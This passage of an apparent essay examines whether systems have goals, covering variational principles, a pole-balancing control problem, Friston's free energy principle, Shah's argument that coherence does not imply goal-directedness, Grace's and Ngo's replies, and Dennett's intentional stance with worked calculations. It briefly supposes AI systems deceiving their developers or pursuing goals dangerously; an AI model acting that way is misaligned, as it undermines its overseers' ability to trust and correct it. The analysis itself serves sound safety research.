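is zero when the tea cools according to this law and positive for every other course. Anyone can do the same with the Navier-Stokes equations, and the river then minimizes something after all, namely its total departure from the equations for rivers.

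Such extended principles don't make Gwern's shortcut work, because the person who writes them down has to know the law first. The blogger also says that turning a system into a variational problem usually takes an understanding of how it moves. Particle physics is an exception, since physicists often guess a Lagrangian from symmetries and derive the equations from it. Very slow, steady viscous flow also has a natural principle, since it dissipates less energy than any other flow of an incompressible fluid with the same velocities at the edges, but rivers move much too fast for this principle to apply.

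The blogger's example of two colliding hard balls is weaker. The blogger says the action integral would still be stationary if the balls bounced off in the wrong direction, but that is true only if the comparison paths all collide at the same place and time. If the place and time can vary, the principle of stationary action gives the right rebound for collisions that lose no energy, much as Fermat's principle gives the right angle for light at a mirror.

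Gwern could answer that the molecules in a river obey the principle of least action even if the equations for the river as a whole do not. But then he would have to follow every molecule, and his case depended on avoiding that. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that the shortcut is nearly universal, and it weakens the reason to expect a network to learn it from physics. It doesn't settle what networks learn, since roughly modeling things as agents could still save a network computation where no exact principle exists.

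### Choosing a path and choosing an input

The blogger's most useful point is in an appendix. Gwern treats "minimizing a quantity" and "maximizing a reward" as much the same thing, but an agent that maximizes a reward faces a control problem. It chooses an input, such as a push on a steering wheel, and the world responds according to dynamics the agent did not choose.

Suppose a motor balances a pole. Let x be the pole's tilt and u the motor's push. In a simplified model, the tilt grows at a rate equal to its own size, plus whatever the motor adds:

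dx/dt = x + u

The designer wants little tilt and little effort from the motor, so the cost to keep low is

∫ (3x² + u²) dt

If we choose the push u at each moment to minimize the cost, treating the tilt as fixed, we get u = 0. The motor then never runs, the pole falls, and in this model the cost grows without limit. The calculation leaves out how a push now changes the tilt later.

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation takes this into account. Let V(x) be the lowest possible future cost when the tilt is x, and V′ its slope. Then

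0 = minimum over u of [3x² + u² + V′(x)·(x + u)]

The first two terms are the cost now, and the last is the rate at which the future cost changes. Trying V = px² gives a best push of u = −px and leaves 3 + 2p − p² = 0. The positive solution is p = 3, so the motor should push against the tilt with three times its size. From a starting tilt of 1, the costs are:

| Motor's rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
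| u = 0 | unlimited |
| u = −2x | 3.50 |
| u = −3x | 3.00 |
| u = −4x | 3.17 |

All four rules are compatible with the same physics. Gravity determines how the pole responds to a push, but not which push the motor gives. A falling ball has no such input, so its starting position, its speed and the forces on it determine its path.

The formal boundary is less sharp than *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* suggests. Mathematicians can treat a control problem as a variational problem with the dynamics as a constraint. They can also describe the ball as a controller that "chooses" its velocity at every moment to minimize the integral of the Lagrangian over time. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation then becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which physicists already use for ordinary motion. But the ball's options are only mathematical. An engineer can replace the motor's rule without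 changing gravity or the pole, whereas nobody can give the ball a different rule for its velocity without changing the forces on it.

Having an input to choose is also not enough to give a system a goal. The motor may contain only a fixed multiplier of −3, in which case it applies the engineer's solution to the control problem.

The distinction also bears on Gwern's claim about networks. He notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, borrows heavily from variational methods. The blogger replies that reinforcement learning solves control problems, and doubts that a network trained this way would reinvent such methods for the individual problems it meets. That doubt looks too strong. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose team found that networks with memory learned how to learn when trained with rewards on a series of related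 tasks. "You can't avoid this happening," he said. But those networks chose actions and received rewards. A network that only predicts orbits does neither, so Botvinick's result is poor evidence that it would learn to act like an agent.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, the most ambitious attempt to describe physical systems as agents. It began as a theory of the brain, and its advocates now apply it to almost anything that persists.

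A living cell lasts only as long as its temperature, chemistry and so on stay within certain limits. It also has a boundary, and the inside and the outside affect each other only through it. The theory calls the boundary's states a Markov blanket: given those states, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. The inside nevertheless carries information about the outside, so an observer can describe it as holding probabilistic beliefs about what lies beyond the boundary. The principle holds that such a system behaves as if it were revising those beliefs, and acting on the world, to reduce a quantity called variational free energy. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, give the formula:

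F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

Here o is what the system senses, s is the hidden state of the world, m is a model of how the world produces sensations, and Q is the system's current belief. The first term, the surprisal, is large when the sensation is unlikely under the model. The second term measures how far Q is from the belief that Bayes's rule would give. It is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal.

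Suppose an animal's model gives a 20% chance of being in the sun and an 80% chance of being in the shade, and the animal feels hot 90% of the time in the sun and 10% of the time in the shade. When it feels hot, the surprisal is 1.35 (in natural logarithms). If it keeps its 80% belief that it is in the shade, F is 1.86. Revising its belief to a 69% chance of sun lowers F to 1.35, the minimum while it still feels hot. If it moves and then feels cool, F can fall to 0.30. The theory thus treats perception and action as two ways of reducing F.

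Friston's variational free energy is not a physical energy, although its formula resembles one from thermodynamics. Beni and Friston nevertheless call the free energy principle a principle of least action. The "action" here is the total surprisal along a path, so the path of least action is the most likely one. For a system that follows a law but receives random jolts, this is roughly the path that needs the smallest jolts. With no jolts, the system obeys its law. This action resembles the integral for the cooling tea, which was zero when the tea obeyed the law of cooling. The resemblance explains how the principle can cover friction and heat loss, and why following such a path is weak evidence of an aim.

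Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that many readers of the free energy principle mistake a feature of its mathematics for a feature of nature, an error philosophers call reification. Andrews compares the principle to a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka proposed in 1910 for chemical reactions. Vito Volterra later used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish flourished in the Adriatic when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War. The equations describe chemicals or fish only when a scientist interprets them that way. Andrews considers the principle a similarly empty formalism. If a scientist models something with it and grants its assumptions, a "generative model" of the thing's surroundings follows automatically, but this reveals nothing new about the thing itself. Andrews accepts this emptiness and objects only to literal readings, such as a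 2018 paper by Maxwell Ramstead and two colleagues that makes such a model part of the definition of being alive.

Thomas van Es (2020) had already argued in *Living models or life modelled?* that these models are scientific instruments that belong only to the scientists who study organisms, not to the organisms themselves. Andrews agrees with much of this conclusion but thinks van Es conflates a scientist's model with a "generative model" in the statistical sense, which is only a joint probability distribution.

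Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that accusing the free energy principle of confusing map with territory is itself a fallacy. They present the principle as a theory of inferences about inferences, which scientists use to model things that themselves look as if they model their surroundings. Maps are therefore part of the theory's subject matter, so including them is not a confusion. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence and describes the principle metaphorically as "a map of any possible map whatsoever". Ramstead and his co-authors also say that the inference is an "as if" description and that the principle itself is unfalsifiable. Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, likewise notes that the founding papers often use phrases such as "as if" and "appears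 to".

The reply answers the charge of confusion, provided that its authors keep to the "as if". But it leaves their position close to that of Andrews and of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* and notes that its proponents agree. If the description fits anything that meets the assumptions, its fit to a particular system cannot show that the system has a goal.

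Beni and Friston accept that something more is needed. They allow that cooling tea, the weather and evolution are directed towards an end in a thin sense, but write that "you and I can have ‘goals’, but the weather cannot". They distinguish the two cases by whether a system's model covers the future consequences of its own possible actions. A woman who adds cold milk to her tea compares the risk of a scalded tongue with what she would learn from a cautious sip, whereas the tea's rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature between it and its surroundings. This criterion brings back the structure of the control problem, with an input and a forecast of what each choice would do. The forecast is what separates the woman from the tea, since the free energy principle applies to both.

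In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) starts from an account on which even a fire counts as a minimal form of life. He admits that this notion of agency is so thin that it "seems to rule nothing out", including the hardware that runs AI systems. He therefore also requires that random physical fluctuations inside the system help drive its behaviour. They do so in living things, but digital computers suppress them. On this view, today's AI systems have no motivation of their own. But the requirement concerns where behaviour gets its energy and variety, and a digital controller that fails it could still choose its control inputs by forecasting their results.

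## The objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility

Anyone can write the law of cooling into an integral so that the integral is lowest when tea cools as it actually does. Likewise, anyone can write a system's policy into a utility function so that the system maximizes that function. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact against a popular argument that very intelligent machines must have goals.

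That argument relies on what AI researchers call coherence theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles over a set of alternatives. Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences among them, and meets two further technical conditions. Then there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

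The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why such conditions matter in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He borrows Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis in circles. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because some other strategy does strictly better. A very intelligent machine would presumably avoid any dominated strategy that a human could spot, so it would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility. Many people then concluded that it would have a goal and pursue it relentlessly, but Shah objected to this last step.

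### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's construction assigns a number to each pair of a history h and an action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system collects 1 at every step, and nothing can collect more than that.

Suppose a robot twitches left or right three times and observes only its own earlier twitches. It could face seven histories: the empty one at the start, two after one twitch and four after two. Before switching the robot on, someone tosses a coin for each history to choose the next twitch, and stores the results. The coins give right at the start, right after left, and left after right. For the third twitch, they give left after left-left, right after left-right, left after right-left and right after right-right. The robot therefore twitches right, left, left. The middle column of the table below gives the total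 of Shah's U for each sequence the robot could have produced.

| Sequence | Total under Shah's U | Total with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| right, left, left (actual) | 3 | 3 |
| right, left, right | 2 | 2 |
| right, right, right | 2 | 1 |
| right, right, left | 1 | 1 |
| left, right, right | 2 | 0 |
| left, right, left | 1 | 0 |
| left, left, left | 1 | 0 |
| left, left, right | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains a correction from a commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction. Suppose the robot stands near the edge of a table. If it first twitches right, it falls off after three steps, but if it first twitches left, it can go on for ten. Under Shah's original rule, a robot that first twitched left would lose one point and could then collect nine, so the actual policy would no longer be the best. The commenter's remedy is to keep the utility at 0 forever after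 the first departure from the policy. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed an endless run, for which either version works.

If the robot tosses its coins during the run, its history does not determine its next action, and all eight sequences are equally likely. It then maximizes expected utility only if all eight have the same utility.

A function that assigns the same value to everything also appears in machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is optimal and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because every policy then does equally well. If a robot walks from room A to room B and stays there, its behaviour is optimal whenever the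 reward in B is at least as high as the reward in A, including when both are zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of Ng and Russell's paper, notes that they considered the stricter requirement that the observed policy be better than every other policy. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but not a reward of one millionth in room B and nothing in room A. Ng and Russell therefore treated the choice of reward as an optimization problem. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the aim as a reward that clearly separates desired policies from undesired ones.

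Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. If an agent values some randomness as well as reward, and so takes better actions more often but not always, they can recover its reward by observing it in sufficiently different environments. This helps to find out which goal an agent has, but not whether a system has a goal, because the method assumes from the start that the system is maximizing a reward.

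### What the objection refutes

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) sets out Shah's argument in three lines:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximizes some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximizes some utility function does not imply that the behaviour is goal-directed.

According to the comment, the argument is technically sound but lacks a connection between coherence and goals. The construction establishes the first claim, and the twitching robot is a good example for the second. Anyone who rejects the second claim has to say that the robot is pursuing a goal, and then the word "goal" no longer distinguishes one system from another.

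One might object that the robot is stupid, while the original argument was about very intelligent machines. Shah replies that a machine could contain a part that predicts the future extremely well but has no influence on what the machine does. He admits that nobody would build such a machine, but we conclude that from what we know about builders, not from the theorem.

He also tests how much the theorem could contribute by considering a machine that can predict everything with certainty. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern probabilities, so little applies to this machine except the ban on circular preferences. The machine would be no less dangerous than one that faces uncertainty, and it is hard to believe that this ban alone could establish the danger.

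What the argument refutes, then, is the inference from coherence theorems alone to goals. People sometimes take it to show that all talk of goals is empty, and this is a mistake. "The thermostat keeps the room close to 20 degrees" names a measure in advance, and the statement would be false of a broken thermostat. Shah's U can't be false of anything, because whoever writes it down looks at the policy first. One commenter called it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. (Some researchers hope to exclude such functions by counting only those that are simpler than the behaviour they explain.)

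The argument also does not show that future machines will lack goals. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. He expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step. AI researchers often cite theorems as showing that anything that fails to maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, but the essay argues that no such theorem exists. The weak point is the assumption that an agent can compare any two lotteries. Suppose a traveller can't rank a week at the coast against a week in the mountains, and an extra dollar on either side wouldn't give her a preference. She could swap the coast plus a dollar for the mountains, then the mountains for the coast, and lose a dollar.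 Although no single utility function represents her preferences, she can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If this is right, even the claim that intelligent machines will look like utility maximizers needs more support than the theorems provide.

### What utility may range over

Shah's U is trivial because it can assign numbers to histories. Suppose we allow the twitching robot only a utility function over outcomes, and let the outcome be its final position, which shifts one unit left or right with each twitch. Its actual run ends one unit to the left of the start, so a function that ranks that position first fits the run, but it doesn't fit the rest of the policy. After left-right, the robot is back at its starting point, and the stored coin toss sends it right. After right-left, it is at the same point with the same two options,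 and it goes left. No function of the final position makes both choices better than their alternatives. A function can fit both only by ranking the two resulting positions equally, as a reward of zero everywhere would.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes the general point that any policy is optimal for some set of rewards if one can freely choose the rewards for the earlier steps, because the reward for whatever the policy does now can be set high enough to outweigh everything later. The theorem therefore restricts utility to final states. On this view, coherence is about whether a system maximizes utility over some specified things, not whether it maximizes utility over anything at all.

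Economists have used this kind of restriction for decades. A shopper has 4 to spend on two goods on each trip. On her first trip the prices are 2 and 1, and she buys two units of the first good and none of the second, or (2, 0). On her second trip the prices are 1 and 2, and she buys (0, 2).

Suppose she has a utility function over bundles and always prefers more to less. On the first trip she could have afforded (1, 2), which is (0, 2) plus one unit. She chose (2, 0) instead, so she must rank (2, 0) above (0, 2). On the second trip she could have afforded (2, 1), which is (2, 0) plus one unit, but she chose (0, 2), so she must rank (0, 2) above (2, 0). No utility function can rank each bundle above the other. Without the assumption that she prefers more to less, a function that gave every bundle the same score would fit both purchases.

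In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that covers any finite list of prices and purchases. A utility function that always prefers more fits the whole list exactly when one can find a number Uᵢ for each purchase i, and a positive number λᵢ, such that for every pair of purchases

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ · (cost of purchase j at the prices of trip i − amount spent on trip i)

Here Uᵢ is the utility of the purchase and λᵢ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. Each of her two purchases would have cost 2 on the other trip, when she spent 4. The conditions are therefore U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. If she had bought (2, 1) on the second trip, she would have passed, because that bundle was too expensive for her on the first.

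Now let the utility function depend on the trip as well as the bundle. On the first trip it gives 3 points for each unit of the first good and 1 for each unit of the second, and on the second trip it does the reverse. Her purchase scores 6 each time, more than anything else she could have afforded, and more of either good is still better. This removes the contradiction, because "(0, 2) on the second trip" was not an option on the first. The same change works for all shoppers who spend their whole budget, so none of them can fail Afriat's test.

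The test is informative only when we limit what counts as a different option, and even then a pass may mean little. Suppose a shopper spends all her money on each trip but picks a point on the budget line at random. She contradicts herself only if she buys at least 4/3 units of the first good on the first trip and at least 4/3 units of the second good on the second. Each of these purchases has a probability of one third, so she passes eight times out of nine. More trips at varied prices would make the test harder, but a random shopper can still pass by luck, because passing shows only that her choices were consistent.

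One possible reply is to allow utility functions only over outcomes, not over histories, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If her utility function ranges over places, she has paid $150 to end up where she started, but if it ranges over histories, she may have wanted the round trip.

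Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires the first reading, and that it would exclude some sensible goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Records can disappear, so there may be no single moment at which the state of the world shows whether she succeeded. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song and would not be satisfied to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest.

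Even the restriction to states doesn't strictly rule out any behaviour. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the journey, so she isn't in the same state as before. People usually ignore such details, and call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later, even though that person now remembers the first offer. But no theorem stops an agent from caring enormously about details like the pattern of static on a television screen. Ngo later lost confidence in his particular definitions, though not in the main point.

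Philosophers had encountered this problem in the theory of rational choice. In John Broome's example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse. His preferences seem circular, but they are not if staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different option from staying at home without having turned it down.

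Broome saw that if unlimited distinctions of this kind were allowed, the ban on circular preferences would forbid nothing. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier also thought that fine distinctions threatened to trivialize the whole theory. He noted that behaviour alone can never show that someone has circular preferences, because a later choice is always between slightly different things. His solution is, roughly, to use the distinctions that the chooser herself was making, which one can try to discover by asking her.

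Under Broome's rule, whether we can attribute a goal to a system depends on what it is reasonable to care about, but an artificial system might care about something that no reasonable person would. Dreier's answer avoids this problem but requires facts about the system beyond its choices, and an AI system's reports may not be reliable evidence of the distinctions it draws.

### Whether training removes the circles

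In a later comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky objected that it missed how the argument works. Suppose someone would pay a penny for each of three trades that together return her to the fruit she started with. A trader can take three cents from her and repeat the cycle. Yudkowsky grants that a utility function over histories could rank this cycle above everything else. But he thinks training would eliminate such a preference, because nearly any training environment that grades strategies by later outcomes also penalizes those that go through such cycles. He gives the same explanation for why animals mostly behave as if they ranked what they want.

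Another commenter replied that the argument now has two parts. The first is the claim that outcomes are what matter to the system, which still needs a reason to support it. The second is a claim about what a highly competent system will do if outcomes are what matter to it. Yudkowsky's point about training is a good reason to believe the first part, and the commenter thought it a strong one, since developers already train models on whether their final answers are correct. But it is a claim about how people train machines and what training does to them, and no theorem could establish that. Shah had similarly said that he has no further use for his construction once someone gives a reason of this kind.

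The commenter illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers who play a stock-market game for pretend money but don't care about the money and only want the displayed prices to match their favourite silly numbers. Anyone who did care about the money could easily profit from them, and the teenagers would still be getting what they wanted. A critic answered that the teenagers would soon run out of money, after which more coherent players would dominate the trading. Both are right, but the critic's answer relies on a selection process in which players need money to keep their influence.

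Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "coherence arguments" means. One participant used the term for a wide class of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's point about training. The commenter who had divided the argument in two answered that people had always used it for the second, conditional part alone. Under either definition, Yudkowsky's reply is the better argument for expecting goals, and Shah's objection does not weaken it.

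How far it reaches depends on what training rewards. Suppose trainers reward the twitching robot for ending up on the right. Going left after right-left now loses it reward, so training will correct that choice if it visits this history. But a robot that has learned to go right every time may never visit left-left again, so the old coin toss can stay in the table. Training puts pressure only on circles that reduce reward during training. Unlike a table, a neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to others, so it may become consistent in situations it has never encountered. Researchers have begun to measure whether this happens in language models.

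### Pressure from conflicts inside

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes two objections to the way people use Shah's argument. The first is that it considers only what coherence logically implies. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may still make some behaviour much more likely.

Her second objection is that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent. An assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade that adds morning classes, for $7, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer can find a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps one that values agreeing to offers. But suppose the program actually prefers having a membership, having a better one and saving money,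 and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is giving away money it prefers to keep, and it has a reason to change.

Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there, while the couple in the second are stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off eventually. A twitching creature with conflicting urges may also come to behave quite differently if it can notice the conflict and do something about it. She expects similar pressure to change from designers who want their systems to waste less, and from competition with more coherent rivals.

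She also expects the changes to be small. A creature that trades red balls for between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. It will then pursue roughly its old aims more effectively because it no longer works against itself, which is why she thinks the pressure tends towards goal-directedness. A creature that consistently gives fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no such internal pressure to change. But if it trades on behalf of an owner who refuses to give thirteen, the owner has a reason to change it.

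Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. The pressure also depends on how a system is built. The robot with the stored coin tosses has no conflicting urges and no means of revising the table, so nothing inside it would push it towards a goal.

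Shah's reply showed that he and Grace disagreed less than it had seemed. He accepted that the argument works for a system that already cares about something reasonably simple, but he doubted the step from being intelligent to caring about anything. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly, which means having some drive towards something at least some of the time, and having them strongly, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence could take a system from weak goals to strong ones, but both thought it probably had no effect on a system without any goals. Shah considered the step to weak goals a relatively weak part of the existing arguments.

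In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo wrote that the missing piece was an account of what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer, and that a stronger argument for why systems will become one would not help. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't establish what a person's health points are.

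Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a theorem showing doctors how to allocate care using health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system could help doctors decide whom to treat first. But he thought it would mislead anyone who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the concept has no meaning at the level of cells and tissues. He feared that people who use utilities to reason about the design of AI systems make the same mistake.

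Ngo criticizes Grace for appealing to preferences inside the system without saying what they are. She comes closest in a footnote, where she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Ngo replies that this again derives preferences from behaviour, and so remains open to Shah's objection.

That reply seems too quick. If the outcomes are final positions, the twitching robot does not meet the footnote's condition, since from the same point it sometimes goes left and sometimes right. It meets the condition only if outcomes can include its past twitches, so the definition does rule out some behaviour once an observer has fixed what counts as an outcome. Ngo's complaint is a stronger objection to the other half of Grace's case, the idea of a conflict inside the system. In the parked car, we know there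 are two people and what each wants. To say that two tendencies in a neural network conflict, someone would first have to say which parts of the network count as preferences, and nobody in the exchange offered a way to do that.

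## Goals as the description that predicts best

Nobody can use Shah's utility function to predict what the twitching robot will do next, because writing the function down requires already knowing what the robot will do. Daniel Dennett proposed a test that excludes such cases. He argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts much of what it does.

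### Three stances and a lectern

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction, called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But they would need the physical stance to predict what the clock will do when it is pumped full of liquid helium.

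A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. This often narrows the options without picking out a single one. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering.

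The stance seems to work on too many things. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump. Dennett could even apply the stance to the lectern in his lecture room, by supposing that it is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world, and wants above all to remain there. The stance then correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

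Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would do nothing and he chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same answer works for Shah's utility function. By contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. Lightning is less clear because, as Dennett accepts, the stance did help the electrician a little.

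Describing a simple system as having a goal may predict its behavior without settling what the goal is about. A thermostat's controller can also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if an engineer connects it to different sensors and switches, so Dennett doubts that it has any belief about heat as such. The engineer could then add a camera that recognizes shivering people, and let the device buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes it more reasonable to say that its goal concerns the temperature of the room it heats.

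### Real patterns

The test in *True Believers* depends on what predictors find useful, but *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers one that does not. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each. His program made each frame by drawing five black bars on a white ground and adding varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the instruction "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions usually takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found it.

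In two of the frames, a quarter of the dots are noise. An efficient code for the exceptions in each needs about 730 bits, so the bars are a real pattern as long as describing them takes fewer than 170 bits. In another frame, the noise has obliterated the bars, and a description that mentions them is slightly longer than a plain list of the dots. Dennett sees no pattern in that frame, although the same program produced it.

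A short description of old data can still fail to predict new data. The philosopher James McAllister therefore finds two criteria in Dennett's account: economy of description and projectability, roughly whether the pattern holds in new cases.

Dennett calls his position a mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them, like sentences in an inner language. Richard Rorty, at the other extreme, thought the pattern we find in people's behaviour exists only for the observer. Dennett thinks the pattern is objective, whatever machinery produces it. On his view, to have a goal is to fit a certain kind of description, as interpretivists hold, but whether the description fits is a fact about the system.

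Dennett's realism is also mild because he allows two conflicting patterns to be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones use different accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires to predict what she will do. They usually agree, but sometimes one expects her to order steak and the other lobster, and they may even disagree about something important. Each is right in some of these cases and dismisses the errors as noise. If both do equally well in the long run, and neither can find a pattern in the other's successes, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which beliefs are really Ella's.

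### Counting the bits

Suppose a system makes 100 choices between two options. Someone with no theory about it needs 100 bits to record them, the same as for 100 coin tosses. Now suppose she proposes a goal that takes 20 bits to state and correctly predicts 90 of the choices. An efficient code uses short labels for likely events and long ones for unlikely events, so that an event with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A correct prediction then costs 0.152 bits and a miss costs 3.322, which gives

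20 + 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 ≈ 67 bits

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Goal, 90 right | 20 | 47 | 67 |
| Mechanical rule, 90 right | 10 | 47 | 57 |
| Utility function that lists every choice | about 100 | 0 | about 100 |

The goal saves 33 bits, so it describes a real pattern. A 20-bit goal has to predict at least 76 of the 100 choices to save any bits. But if a mechanical rule, such as "turn right at every wall", predicts equally well and takes only 10 bits, the rule is the better description. The goal then adds nothing to the prediction, as with the lectern. A utility function like Shah's predicts every choice but saves no bits, because stating it takes as many bits as listing the choices.

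With more data, the goal can become the shorter description if it predicts better than the rule. With a goal that is right 92% of the time, describing the first 100 choices takes about 60 bits, which is still more than with the rule. The totals are equal after about 150 choices, and for 1,000 choices the goal takes 422 bits and the rule 479. If the two predict equally well, the rule stays 10 bits shorter however many choices there are.

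The same arithmetic complicates what Dennett says about Brown and Jones. Suppose each has a 20-bit theory that predicts 90 of Ella's 100 choices, but they miss different ones. They agree on 80 choices, all correctly, and each is right about half of the other 20. Recording Ella's choices takes 67 bits with either theory alone, but only about 60 with both theories and one extra bit for each disagreement. So there is no reason to prefer Brown's theory to Jones's, as Dennett says, but there is reason to prefer a third description, on which Ella is predictable only where the two theories agree.

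### Three formal versions

Ronny Fernandez, who wrote the three-line version of Shah's argument, responded to that argument by proposing a test of this kind. He compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints the twitches. The other models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks those with the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so Fernandez does not count the robot as goal-directed. A chess program does count as goal-directed under this test, because it is much easier to predict its moves by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

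Fernandez uses two standards of efficiency: the time and effort a particular observer needs to make a prediction, and the length of the shortest program that makes it. Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the first standard but not to the second, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on the observer. Another commenter objected on practical grounds that developers would have to work out how a planned AI system behaves to find out whether it is best described as having a goal, and then they could check directly whether it would deceive them.

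Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison probabilistic and tried it out. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimizes. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes's rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

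In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually took one of the best steps towards it, with some rate of error. The scores below are minus the natural logarithms of D and A, so lower is better.

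| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 100,000 to 1 for agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | About 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
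| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for device |

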